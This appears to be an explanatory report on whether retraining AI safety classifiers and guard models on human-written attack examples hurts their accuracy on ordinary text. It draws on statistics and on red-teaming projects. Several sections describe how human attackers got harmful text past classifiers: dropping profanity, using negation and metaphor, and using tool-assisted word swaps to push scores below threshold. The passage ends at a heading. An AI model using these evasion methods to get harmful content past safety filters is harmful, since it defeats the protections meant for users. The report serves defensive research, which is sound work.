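# Training safety classifiers on human-written attack examples: what happens to performance on ordinary data

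## What is trained, attacked and measured

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. Social networks use such classifiers to find hate speech. Chatbot developers use them to screen users' messages and the bot's replies, and a classifier that does this for a large language model is often called a guard model. What counts as harmful depends on the use, and can include an insult, a description of an injury or a request for help with a chemical weapon.

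Developers of safety classifiers try to find weak spots before people who want to get harmful text past the classifier do. They ask people to write texts that the current classifier gets wrong, label those texts correctly and retrain the classifier with them. The texts are called attack examples, and the retraining is a form of adversarial training. It is meant to make the classifier harder to fool, but most of the text a classifier handles comes from people who aren't trying to fool it. This report calls such text ordinary data, and researchers call it "in-distribution" or "in-domain" data. Adversarial training could make a classifier worse on ordinary data, leave its performance unchanged or even improve it.

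### From a score to a decision

Most current safety classifiers are adapted language models. The language model converts the text into a list of numbers, x. A final layer multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b (the bias), and applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), to get a score between 0 and 1. With the weights written as w, the score is s = σ(w·x + b). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for a guard model that needs very little compute, where x comes from the internal activations of the chatbot it protects.

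The classifier flags every text whose score s exceeds a chosen threshold t. The effect of a flag depends on the product. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cuts off a chatbot's answer as soon as the score passes the threshold. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) filters a story generator, discarding each flagged sentence and having the generator write another. Some developers keep the threshold fixed and adjust the bias b after training, as *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) does with its detector of offensive messages. Raising the bias has the same effect as lowering the threshold, because s > t exactly when w·x > ln(t/(1 − t)) − b.

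An invented example shows what the threshold does. One classifier labels the same batch of 1,000 texts, 50 harmful and 950 harmless, at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts flagged (of 50) | 40 | 47 |
| Harmless texts flagged (of 950) | 19 | 95 |
| False positive rate | 19/950 = 2% | 95/950 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 3/50 = 6% |
| Precision | 40/59 = 68% | 47/142 = 33% |
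| Recall | 40/50 = 80% | 47/50 = 94% |
| F1 | 73% | 49% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful texts that are flagged, or one minus the false negative rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and it drops sharply when either is low. Accuracy is of little use here because a program that never flagged anything would get 95% of the batch right, compared with 97.1% for the classifier at the threshold of 0.5.

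These measures react differently to the base rate, the share of harmful texts in the data. Each of the two error rates is calculated within one class, so neither changes with the base rate, but precision and F1 do. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew 240,000 posts at random from a single day of Twitter in September 2022 and had three annotators label each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful. If the invented classifier were run on 100,000 posts at that base rate, with the threshold still at 0.5 and both error rates unchanged, it would catch 560 of the 700 hateful posts and wrongly flag 1,986 others. Precision would fall from 68% to 22% and F1 from 73% to 35%.

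Other kinds of harm are even rarer. Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017% (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2022).

This rarity is why performance on ordinary data matters. Tonneau and colleagues sampled a day with about 375 million posts. If 0.7% of all of them were hateful, that makes some 2.6 million hateful posts, and a rise of one percentage point in a classifier's false positive rate would wrongly flag another 3.7 million. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) built chatbots that change the subject when the classifier raises a flag. They warn that conversation suffers if this happens too often after harmless remarks. Sharma and colleagues list a low false positive rate among the conditions for deploying a guard model.

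### The attack-and-retrain loop

Dinan and colleagues gave the loop a form that later researchers adopted. They started with a classifier trained on Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a public dataset of comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. They then asked crowdworkers to write messages that the classifier marked as safe but that the workers considered offensive. The instructions explained "offensive" as not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". Workers saw the classifier's result immediately and had two tries for each point, so they could learn where the classifier was weak.

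Once they had 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier on these and the Wikipedia comments, then sent the new version out for attack. That completed one round. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one, and each retraining used the attack examples from all rounds so far. Because every attack message was offensive, the researchers added nine safe chat utterances for each one to match the proportions of the Wikipedia data. They ran three rounds on single messages and one more on replies within a conversation.

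Later projects kept the loop but changed parts of it. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) replaced the crowd with 20 trained annotators and ran four rounds of roughly 10,000 entries each. Annotators could attack with hateful texts that look harmless or harmless texts that look hateful. Labelling also became a separate step. In the first round, a second annotator checked every entry, experts reviewed the 1,011 marked as incorrect, and 385 of those were removed from the dataset. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) applies the loop to German hate speech, also over four rounds, and uses its now-common name, dynamic adversarial data collection.

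Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers attack a chatbot instead of the classifier, goading the chatbot into saying something offensive. They then trained the classifier on the resulting dialogues, so its training texts came partly from people and partly from the chatbot.

In the usual form of the loop, each attack example targets a particular classifier. Ziegler and colleagues accepted a text only if the current classifier scored it below 0.05 and its writer believed it described an injury. That classifier therefore misses all of these examples, so its retrained successor is bound to look better if researchers later test both on them.

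### Texts that people write and texts that machines perturb

"Adversarial training" usually has a narrower meaning in machine learning than it does here, which can cause confusion. In most work on image classifiers, a program searches for a small change to an existing image. It may use any altered image x′ within a fixed distance ε of the original x (‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε), and the altered image keeps the original's label because a change that small does not affect what the image shows. Automatic attacks on text often rely on a similar assumption, that a sentence keeps its meaning when the program misspells a word, replaces letters with digits or appends something irrelevant. Dinan and colleagues point out that this assumption is less safe for sentences than for images, since changing one word can reverse what a sentence means.

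Human attackers can write any text, with no bound ε on how far it departs from an existing example. Ziegler and colleagues describe their attackers' search space as unrestricted, requiring only that the text be harmful and that the classifier miss it. The crowdworkers who attacked the offensive-message detector used figures of speech, such as snakes hiding in the grass, and insults that take some knowledge of the world to understand. Small edits to a Wikipedia comment would not produce a reply like "reading the menu doesnt count", which came from a conversation about cooking and reading and is an insult only because the other speaker had said how much they love to read.

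Someone has to label each human-written attack, because there is no original example to take a label from. The attacks can also lie at any distance from ordinary data, so we can learn little about their side effects on a text classifier from findings about small perturbations on image classifiers.

Some examples fall between the two kinds. Vidgen and colleagues had annotators create contrast pairs by making a minimal edit to a text so that its label flips, for example by changing the target of an attack from a minority group to the local council. These edits are as small as a machine's, but they are meant to change the label, which machine edits are designed to preserve. Ziegler and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase human attacks, and gave their attackers a tool that suggested replacement words. Sharma and colleagues trained their guard models on text generated entirely by language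 models from written rules. Their results are good evidence on how to measure false alarms in live use, but weak evidence on how training on human-written attacks affects a classifier.

### Three meanings of ordinary data

A claim that ordinary performance held up can rest on three quite different kinds of test.

The most common source of ordinary data is the test split of the original benchmark. Dinan and colleagues set aside a tenth of the Wikipedia comments, nearly 16,000, and scored every retrained classifier on them. This is a good test of whether a classifier can still do its original task. How well the results predict performance in deployment depends on how closely the benchmark resembles the data the classifier will process, and an offensive-message detector for chatbots will rarely be given arguments between Wikipedia editors.

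Another test uses a fresh sample of the inputs a system receives, or would receive, in use. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 new story snippets. Unlike the training stories, these were not selected for a high chance of injury, so 2.4% of the test snippets contained an injury, compared with 10% of the initial training snippets. They still call the new sample in-distribution. Companies with live products can test on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their guard model, which flagged 0.05% of the traffic. This flag rate equals π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR, where π is the base rate of harmful traffic and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. When π is tiny, the flag rate puts an upper limit on the false positive rate but gives almost no information about missed harm.

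The loosest usage counts older attack examples as ordinary data. Vidgen and colleagues tested each new classifier on the test sets from earlier rounds, and Xu and colleagues tested theirs on the attack messages from Dinan's project as well as the Wikipedia comments. Testing on older attacks shows whether a classifier gets worse at them after training on new ones, but hardly anything in such a test set resembles normal use. Hateful entries make up 54% of the dataset from Vidgen and colleagues, compared with the 0.7% found on Twitter. Xu and colleagues argue that their own attack set is the closest of their tests to deployment, because it alone contains conversations between people and bots. That is a fair point about the format, but about 40% of the set's utterances are offensive because the crowdworkers were trying to provoke the bot.

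The choice of test data can greatly change how well a classifier appears to perform. Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available hate speech detectors on three sorts of data and compared them by average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. The detectors averaged 87.2% on a suite of short texts that probe known weaknesses, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random day of Twitter. Part of that fall comes from the base rate of hate speech, which is far higher in the test suite than on Twitter, because a detector that scored posts at random would get an average precision about equal to the base rate. The rest comes from the content of real traffic, which includes many posts that are rude without being hateful. On average, these made up 32.3% of the 50 posts that the best detector for each language or country scored highest.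 Markov and colleagues found a similar mismatch at OpenAI, where production texts were much longer than those in public datasets, and classifiers trained on the public data did poorly. A retrained classifier could therefore hold steady on a benchmark while raising more false alarms on real traffic.

### Compared with what, and at which threshold

If a classifier scores worse on ordinary data after being retrained with attack examples added, the attacks may not be the cause, because any extra data from a new source might have had the same effect. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, raised a form of this problem for language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared training texts from crowdworkers who had no model to fool, a fixed model to fool, or one that the researchers kept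 updating.

Dinan and colleagues had already built such a control arm for offensive messages. They had workers write a separate set of 3,000 offensive messages under the same instructions, except that there was no classifier to beat. Comparing the original classifier with the control arm measures the effect of extra data of this general sort, and comparing the control arm with the attack-trained classifier measures what the attacking adds. Ziegler and colleagues instead kept the amount of data constant by removing one initial snippet for each attack example they added, so all their classifiers learned from 166,210 texts.

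The choice of threshold can distort even a well-controlled comparison. If retraining only raises every score, the new classifier at a threshold of 0.5 might behave as the old one did at 0.2. On the invented batch, comparing the two at 0.5 would then show false positives rising fivefold, from 19 to 95. But the new classifier would still rank all 1,000 texts in the same order, and an operator could undo the change by raising the threshold. Holding one error rate equal and comparing the other avoids this problem. Cunningham and colleagues do something close to this. Before comparing how well competing guard models resist attack, they set each model's threshold so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

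Dinan and colleagues tuned each classifier's bias to maximize F1 on validation data from its own collection, which was attack messages for one group of classifiers and plainly offensive messages for the other. The classifiers' scores on Wikipedia comments therefore reflect cut-offs chosen on other data.

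## How added attack examples can raise or lower ordinary performance

Adding attack examples to a classifier's training data turns that data into a mixture of two sources. Let β be the share of ordinary texts in the mixture and 1 − β the share of attack examples. If every text counts equally, training looks for the weights that minimize

L_mix = β·L_ord + (1 − β)·L_att

where L_ord and L_att are the average losses on ordinary texts and on attack examples. The loss is a penalty for bad scores, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The formula might suggest that any improvement on attack examples has to come out of performance on ordinary texts. It doesn't have to, as long as one set of weights can do well on both.

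### When both sources follow one labelling rule

Let r(x) be the share of texts with features x that carry the label "harmful". In the mixture, that share is

r_mix(x) = (1 − k(x))·r_ord(x) + k(x)·r_att(x)

where k(x) is the proportion of training texts with those features that are attack examples. If r_ord and r_att are the same, r_mix is the same too, whatever the value of k. The attack examples make some kinds of text more common in training, but the correct score for each kind stays where it was. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift.

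*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024), a set of university lecture slides, gives a short proof that the true rule remains optimal under covariate shift if the model can represent it. For any given x, the true rule assigns the labels an average log-probability at least as high as any other rule does, because the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rules' predictions, which can't be negative. Since this holds for every x, it also holds for any average over x, so the true rule minimizes L_ord, L_att and any mixture of them.

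The result is different if the model is too small to represent the true rule. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, found that with large samples, equal weights are best only if the model can represent the true rule. Otherwise, the best weight for each example is p_ord(x)/p_train(x), its density in the population of interest divided by its density in the training data. With moderate samples, the best weights lie somewhere between these and equal weights. In training a safety classifier, the density-ratio weights would almost remove any attack example that resembles nothing in ordinary use. This would protect ordinary performance but lose most of the benefit the developers wanted from those examples.

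An invented example shows how added attack examples can make a small model worse on ordinary data. Suppose a classifier sees only single words, and its ordinary training data include 100 texts with the word "snake", of which one is harmful and the rest are about reptiles. Developers then add 150 attack examples that call somebody a snake, all correctly labelled as harmful. The classifier can't distinguish these from the reptile texts, so the score that best fits its data for "snake" rises from 1/100 to 151/250, or about 0.60, and it now rates harmless texts about pet snakes as probably harmful. A model that reads whole sentences could learn to tell the insults from the texts about reptiles.

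A fully retrained language model can learn many distinctions of this kind. A single linear layer on fixed activations, such as the guard model that Cunningham and colleagues built, can learn far fewer because it can only reweight existing features.

### A changed base rate moves every score

Harmful and harmless texts often look alike to a classifier even when annotators can tell them apart. The score for such texts depends partly on how common harm was in training. Bayes' theorem separates the two influences. For a classifier that has learned the correct probabilities at base rate π,

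ln[s/(1 − s)] = ln[p(x | harmful)/p(x | harmless)] + ln[π/(1 − π)]

The left side is the log-odds of the score s. The first term on the right measures how much more typical the text is of harmful texts than of harmless ones, and the second depends only on the base rate. If the base rate in training changes to π′ and the texts within each class stay the same, the log-odds of every text move by the same amount:

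ln[π′/(1 − π′)] − ln[π/(1 − π)]

Adding 1,000 harmful attack examples to 8,000 ordinary texts, of which 800 are harmful, raises the share of harmful texts from 10% to 1,800/9,000, or 20%. The odds of harm rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, which adds ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81 to every log-odds. A text that used to score 0.40 had odds of 0.40/0.60 = 2/3. Its new odds are 1.5, so its new score is 0.60, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 now flags it. The same happens to every text that used to score between 0.31 and 0.50. In the formula s = σ(w·x + b), the bias b has risen by 0.81 and the weights w are unchanged.

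An operator can undo this without retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the correction:

s_corrected = (π/π′)·s / [(π/π′)·s + ((1 − π)/(1 − π′))·(1 − s)]

With π = 0.10 and π′ = 0.20, the correction turns a score of 0.60 back into 0.40. Raising the threshold on uncorrected scores from 0.5 to 0.69, where the odds are 2.25, gives the same decisions.

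To see how much the correction matters, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with equal numbers from two classes, then tested it on data with various proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test data, the network's accuracy was 90.1% without the correction and 94.0% after they corrected its outputs using the true proportion. At 50%, which matched the training data, accuracy was 87.0% with or without the correction.

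They also offered a way to estimate the base rate of ordinary data when operators don't know it. The method starts from the training base rate, corrects the scores of a large unlabelled sample, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. This recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy (93.6%), although it put the base rate at 14.7% when the true rate was 10%. An error of that size would be serious for hate speech or self-harm, where the true rate is below 1%.

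The shift can be very large when developers train mainly on attack data. Hateful entries make up 54% of the dataset from Vidgen and colleagues, compared with 0.7% on Twitter, so the odds of hate differ by a factor of about 167. If the texts within each class were alike in both places, which they aren't, a score of 0.5 from a classifier trained on that dataset would mean a 0.6% chance of hate on Twitter. Dinan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by mixing in safe utterances.

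### A moved threshold and a worse ranking

A uniform shift in log-odds doesn't change how the texts are ranked, so choosing a new threshold is enough to correct for it. This is why Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends training on the data as they come and then choosing the threshold, rather than rebalancing the classes in the training set. His argument is about two older families of methods, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, and he notes that naive Bayesian classifiers often rank examples correctly even though their probabilities are badly off.

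The uniform shift depends on an assumption that attack examples tend to break, namely that the added harmful texts resemble the harmful texts already there. People write attack examples precisely because the classifier misses them, so they cluster among texts with low scores. If all the attack examples are harmful, the odds for texts with features x grow by a factor of

1 + (attack examples with features x)/(harmful ordinary texts with features x)

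If the 1,000 attack examples in the earlier calculation were spread out like the 800 harmful ordinary texts, this factor would be 2.25 everywhere. With the single-word classifier, it is 151 for "snake" and 1 for "idiot". The score for "snake" rises to 0.60 while the score for "idiot" stays at 0.50, so "snake" now ranks above "idiot".

Changing the threshold can't repair that, because no threshold flags the "idiot" texts alone once the attack data is added. Before the addition, a threshold of 0.3 flagged only those texts, catching 50 harmful texts with 50 false alarms. Afterwards, the same threshold flags both the "idiot" and "snake" texts, catching 51 harmful texts with 149 false alarms. Raising it to 0.55 makes things worse, because the classifier then flags only the "snake" texts and catches one harmful text with 99 false alarms.

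A rise in false positives at a fixed threshold could come from a shift in the classifier's scores or from a decline in how well it ranks harmful examples above harmless ones. If the ranking is still good, the developers can fix the problem in a few minutes by choosing a new threshold on validation data. If the ranking is worse, they need different training data, different weights or a larger model.

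### Stricter labels near the boundary

The labels on attack examples may not follow the same rule as the labels on ordinary texts. Attackers look for texts that the classifier narrowly gets wrong, and many of these are borderline for people too. In the first round of the project by Vidgen and colleagues, a second annotator disputed about a tenth of the entries. The instructions can also differ between sources. Crowdworkers judging whether a remark would be acceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger may object to things that annotators judging an argument between editors would let pass.

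Suppose that annotators of ordinary data call 30% of some type of borderline text harmful, that the people who label attacks call 80% of it harmful, and that half of the training texts of this type are attack examples. By the formula for r_mix, the classifier should learn a score of 0.55 for these texts. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags texts that annotators of ordinary data mostly call harmless. More data from the same two sources won't help, because the classifier is correctly learning the average of two rules. A larger model helps only if it can tell which source a text came from, and it might then apply the stricter rule only to texts that look like attacks.

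Raising the threshold doesn't solve this either, because the stricter labels raise the classifier's scores only for borderline texts. If the developers prefer the stricter rule, though, the old labels on the ordinary test data are out of date, and the classifier may be closer to what they want than its worse results on that data suggest.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, include the labelling difference in a simple bound. A classifier's error on one source is at most its error on the other, plus the distance between the two distributions of texts, plus the average difference between the two labelling rules. They expect this last difference to be small in practice, which is reasonable for the product reviews they tested the theory on, where star ratings supplied the labels, but less safe for texts that people write as close to the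 boundary as they can.

### A bound for training on a weighted mix

Ben-David and colleagues also prove a bound for the situation that developers face, training on some data of the kind they care about and some that differ. In their terms, ordinary data are the target and attack examples the source. A developer has m labelled texts, a share β of them ordinary, and picks the classifier ĥ that minimizes α times its error rate on the ordinary texts plus 1 − α times its error rate on the attack examples. The weight α can differ from β. With probability at least 1 − δ,

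ε_ord(ĥ) ≤ ε_ord(h*) + 4·√[α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)]·√[(2d·log(2(m + 1)) + 2·log(8/δ))/m] + 2(1 − α)·A

where

A = ½·D + 4·√[(2d·log(2m′) + log(8/δ))/m′] + λ

The left side is the trained classifier's error rate on ordinary data in general, and ε_ord(h*) is the lowest error rate that any classifier of the same type could reach on that data.

The long middle term accounts for the error added by learning from a finite sample. It shrinks as m grows and rises with d, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the type of classifier is. This dimension is the largest number of points that such classifiers can label in every possible way, and for a linear classifier with 1,600 features it is 1,601. The factor containing α equals 1 when all texts count equally (α = β) and grows as the weighting becomes more uneven, because the classifier then depends on fewer examples.

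The last term accounts for the error that can come from learning from the wrong kind of text. D is the divergence between ordinary texts and attack examples, estimated from m′ unlabelled texts of each kind. It measures how much more often two classifiers of the chosen type can disagree on one source than on the other, so differences that such classifiers can't detect don't count. The square root allows for error in that estimate. λ is the lowest total error, on ordinary texts plus attack examples, that any single classifier of this type can reach. It is large when the labels conflict or the model is too small to fit both sources.

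As ordinary data grow and the number of attack examples stays fixed, 1 − β, the attack examples' share of the training data, falls towards zero. If all texts count equally, the harm from training on the wrong kind of text falls too. The possible benefit also disappears, because attack examples help ordinary performance only by making up for a shortage of ordinary data. Once there are about d/A² ordinary texts, the bound is lowest at α = 1, which gives attack examples no weight. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, values that Ben-David and colleagues chose to match their review data, that happens at roughly 3,130 texts. Their formula gives the following weights for 1,000 attack examples.

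| Ordinary texts | Weight on ordinary data if all texts count equally | Weight that minimizes the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 3,130 or more | 0.76 or more | 1.00 |

They tested the pattern on Amazon reviews, training linear classifiers to tell positive from negative clothing reviews with the help of reviews of other products. To estimate the divergence, they trained another classifier to guess which product type a review belonged to. The classifiers made more errors on clothing when the other product type was more distant. The best weight on clothing reviews rose as more of them were available, and with enough clothing reviews, the other reviews stopped being useful. The weight that minimized the bound also gave low error in each test.

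The bound indicates the direction of an effect but not its size. It is an upper limit, and the researchers say that their own datasets were far too small for it to give meaningful error rates. For a language model with hundreds of millions of adjustable weights, d is so large that the cut-off d/A² would exceed any realistic dataset. The theorem also assumes that each source stays fixed, but in the attack-and-retrain loop each round's examples depend on the previous round's classifier. Finally, the theorem concerns the overall error rate on ordinary data, which does not measure resistance to attack and is barely affected by missed harm when harm is rare.

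### Single words and weak cues

Attack examples can also improve ordinary performance by reducing a classifier's reliance on single words. A classifier that treats swearing as a sign of hate will wrongly flag ordinary posts that are merely rude, and Tonneau and colleagues found many such posts among the highest-scoring ones. Training on harmless attack examples full of swearwords, and on hateful ones without any, can teach the classifier to rely on better signs of hate. This improves accuracy on ordinary texts if swearing was a poor guide there, but lowers it if swearing was a good guide that failed only when someone set out to exploit it.

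*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), a paper on image classifiers, gives a precise version of this second case. It constructs a task with two labels, +1 and −1. One feature equals the correct label 95% of the time. There are also n other features, where n is large. Each is a normal variable with variance 1 whose mean is shifted from zero towards the correct label by only η = 3/√n, so it is almost pure noise. With n = 10,000, η is 0.03. Each of these weak features is nearly useless by itself, but a classifier that averages all 10,000 is right more than 99% of the time.

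An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, here 0.06, can't disturb the strong feature but can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. Under this attack, the averaging classifier is right less than 1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. The theorem states that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. Extra data can't change this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

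Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised accuracy on unaltered images when training data were scarce, mainly for handwritten digits, but lowered it when data were plentiful. Mixing unaltered images into each training batch didn't prevent the drop.

Text classifiers probably also use weak cues, such as topic, slang or punctuation, and a human attacker can change many of them at once. But the theorem applies to a classifier that must withstand an attacker who can alter every input in the worst possible way. A round of human attacks produces only a limited set of texts. A classifier can learn to handle those and still use weak cues elsewhere, so the theorem doesn't show that retraining on the attack texts must lower accuracy on ordinary data.

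### Correct labels can still mislead

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, also treat ordinary accuracy and robustness as goals to be balanced. They split a classifier's error under attack into its ordinary error and a boundary error, which comes from inputs that it classifies correctly but that an attacker can alter to make it fail. Their training method, TRADES, lets developers choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for a smaller boundary error.

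In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) attribute the tradeoff to limited training data. They show that extra examples can raise ordinary error even if every label is correct and the model can represent the true rule perfectly. They argue that accuracy and robustness to small image changes don't have to conflict, since people classify images accurately and don't notice the changes.

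Their simplest example is a linear model with three features. Suppose the true rule gives feature 1 a weight of 1 and feature 2 a weight of 0. The only ordinary training example contains feature 3, so it carries no information about the other two weights, and the learning method, which finds the smallest weights that fit the data, sets both to 0. Now add one example that has features 1 and 2 together, correctly labelled 1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5, which improves the weight of feature 1 but makes the weight of feature 2 wrong. If feature 2 has ten times the variance of feature 1 in ordinary data, the ordinary squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75.

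In the general theorem, the reduction in ordinary error is vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv, where v is the part of the true rule that the extra examples reveal, w is the part that remains undetermined, and Σ describes how the features vary, individually and together, in ordinary data. The first term is never negative, so the extra examples raise ordinary error only when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first. In the example, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, so error rises by 1.75.

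Something similar could happen with text. If a batch of attack examples combines a veiled threat with a chatty tone that is otherwise absent from the training data, a classifier might attribute the harmful label equally to the threat and the tone. It would then be more likely to flag chatty messages, which are common in ordinary use. In the linear model, adding one example that has feature 2 alone and the label 0 corrects both weights. A contrast pair supplies that kind of information, because the harmless version keeps the tone and drops the threat.

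If limited data are the cause, the harm to ordinary performance should shrink as training sets grow. Raghunathan and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, where the gap in ordinary error between adversarial and standard training narrowed with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues reported a conflicting trend. Both groups trained against small changes to pixel values, so the kind of attack doesn't explain the disagreement, and it is risky to assume that more data will always remove the harm.

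Raghunathan and colleagues also tested a remedy, robust self-training, measuring accuracy on CIFAR-10. They used a model trained in the standard way to label 500,000 unlabelled images, then trained a new model on both those images and the original ones, with attacks on each set. The added images keep the new model's answers on ordinary inputs close to the first model's.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
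|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points, but only by 3.4 points when combined with self-training. Adversarial training doesn't always lower ordinary accuracy. When the attacks were rotations and shifts of the image, it raised accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and adding self-training raised it to 95.8%.

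The theorem about extra examples applies better to human-written attacks than the one about weak cues, because it doesn't require the added points to lie close to existing ones. But it covers linear regression with more features than examples, and retraining a language model is much more complicated. The remedy would also need changes, since no program can generate a human attack for every text in an unlabelled pool. Developers could keep the simpler half of it by having the old classifier score a large sample of ordinary texts and training the new one to match those scores, but the new classifier would then reproduce the old one's mistakes on those texts.

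## Collecting attack examples and measuring how far they lie from ordinary data

The side effects of training on attack examples depend on how those examples differ from ordinary text, which depends on how developers collect them. The task, the tools and possibly the pay affect what people write. Some differences come from trying to fool a classifier and will appear in most projects. Others come from the habits of a few writers, and a classifier can learn to recognize those habits instead of harmful content.

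### What people write when they have a classifier to beat

Dinan and colleagues compared their attack messages with messages from the control arm, whose writers had no classifier to beat. In each set, they counted the offensive messages that contained a word from a public list of obscenities and those that contained "not".

| Offensive messages | With profanity | With "not" | Average length in characters |
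|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 18.2% | 2.8% | 48.6 |
| Attack round 1 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 53.7 |
| Attack round 2 | 1.5% | 5.5% | 44.5 |
| Attack round 3 | 1.2% | 9.8% | 45.7 |
| Attacks within a conversation | 1.6% | 4.9% | 36.6 |

The original classifier was good at catching swearing, so the attackers almost stopped swearing in the first round. They used more negation, which classifiers often misread. Attacks within a conversation were shorter because the earlier turns supplied part of the insult.

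The researchers also had people hand-code 100 messages from the control arm and 100 from the first attack round, without telling them which were which. Figurative language rose from 11% to 19%, messages that required world knowledge from 8% to 14%, and negation of any kind from 12% to 23%. With samples this small, chance could explain the first two differences, whose standard errors are about 5 and 4 percentage points, but not the drop in bullying from 60% of messages to 28%. The attackers changed their topics as well as their wording, so a simple base-rate correction wouldn't be enough.

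Later rounds also keep a smaller share of the texts. In the first round, 74.3% of the workers' messages got past the classifier. In the third, only 18.3% got past both the original classifier and the latest one. At those rates, 1,000 successful attacks take about 1,350 attempts in the first round and 5,500 in the third.

### Why a low-score target produces borderline harm

Ziegler and colleagues ran their injury experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In the tool-assisted attacks, contractors started from a snippet that described an injury and rewrote it until its classifier score fell below 0.05. The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the score. Clicking a word opened a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. Ziegler and colleagues report that the tool cut the average time to find an attack on the original classifier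 from 20 minutes to 13.

Contractors had to minimize the classifier's score while keeping the text injurious. A reasonably good classifier gives higher scores to clearer descriptions of injury, so many edits that lower the score also make the injury less clear. A contractor can keep making such edits until one more would remove the injury altogether, so the final text tends to lie close to the border between injurious and harmless. The instructions also said that "your label for it should still clearly be a Yes", but the score was the feedback contractors could see as they worked.

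dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, blames the instructions rather than the contractors for the many borderline attacks. In a typical example, a character has just struggled to slit someone's throat. In the new sentence, she remarks that her companion made it look easy the day before, which only implies the earlier killing.

The classifier also had much worse failures. Using the same tools, a Redwood researcher took about 40 minutes to write a text in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. dmz suggests rewarding contractors for the most egregious injury they can get past the classifier. This would reverse the task, since contractors would try to make the injury as severe as possible while keeping the score under a set limit.

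The labels also suggest that many attacks were close to the border between injurious and harmless text. Injuries appear in 2.4% of the ordinary test snippets, 46% of the manual attacks and 62% of the tool-assisted attacks used for training. (The later post gives 79% for the tool-assisted set.) Contractors were supposed to submit only texts they believed were injurious, but more than half of the manual attacks were ultimately labeled harmless. The classifier is right to give a harmless text a low score, so many of these "attack examples" had not fooled it.

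Labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary test snippets and 10.2% of the test attacks. The attacks were harder to label, but these percentages exaggerate the difference, because two people will nearly always agree on data that are almost entirely harmless. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 1 when two labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If each labeller called snippets injurious at the overall rate for that test set, 2.4% for ordinary snippets and 84% for attacks, kappa would be about 0.92 for the ordinary snippets and 0.62 for the attacks.

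The labelling rules also differed slightly. Labellers of the training data could answer "Unsure", which the researchers counted as injurious. Labellers of the ordinary test set didn't have this option because of a miscommunication with a vendor. Doubtful texts were therefore more likely to count as injurious in the training data than in the test set.

### Clear labels and realistic attacks

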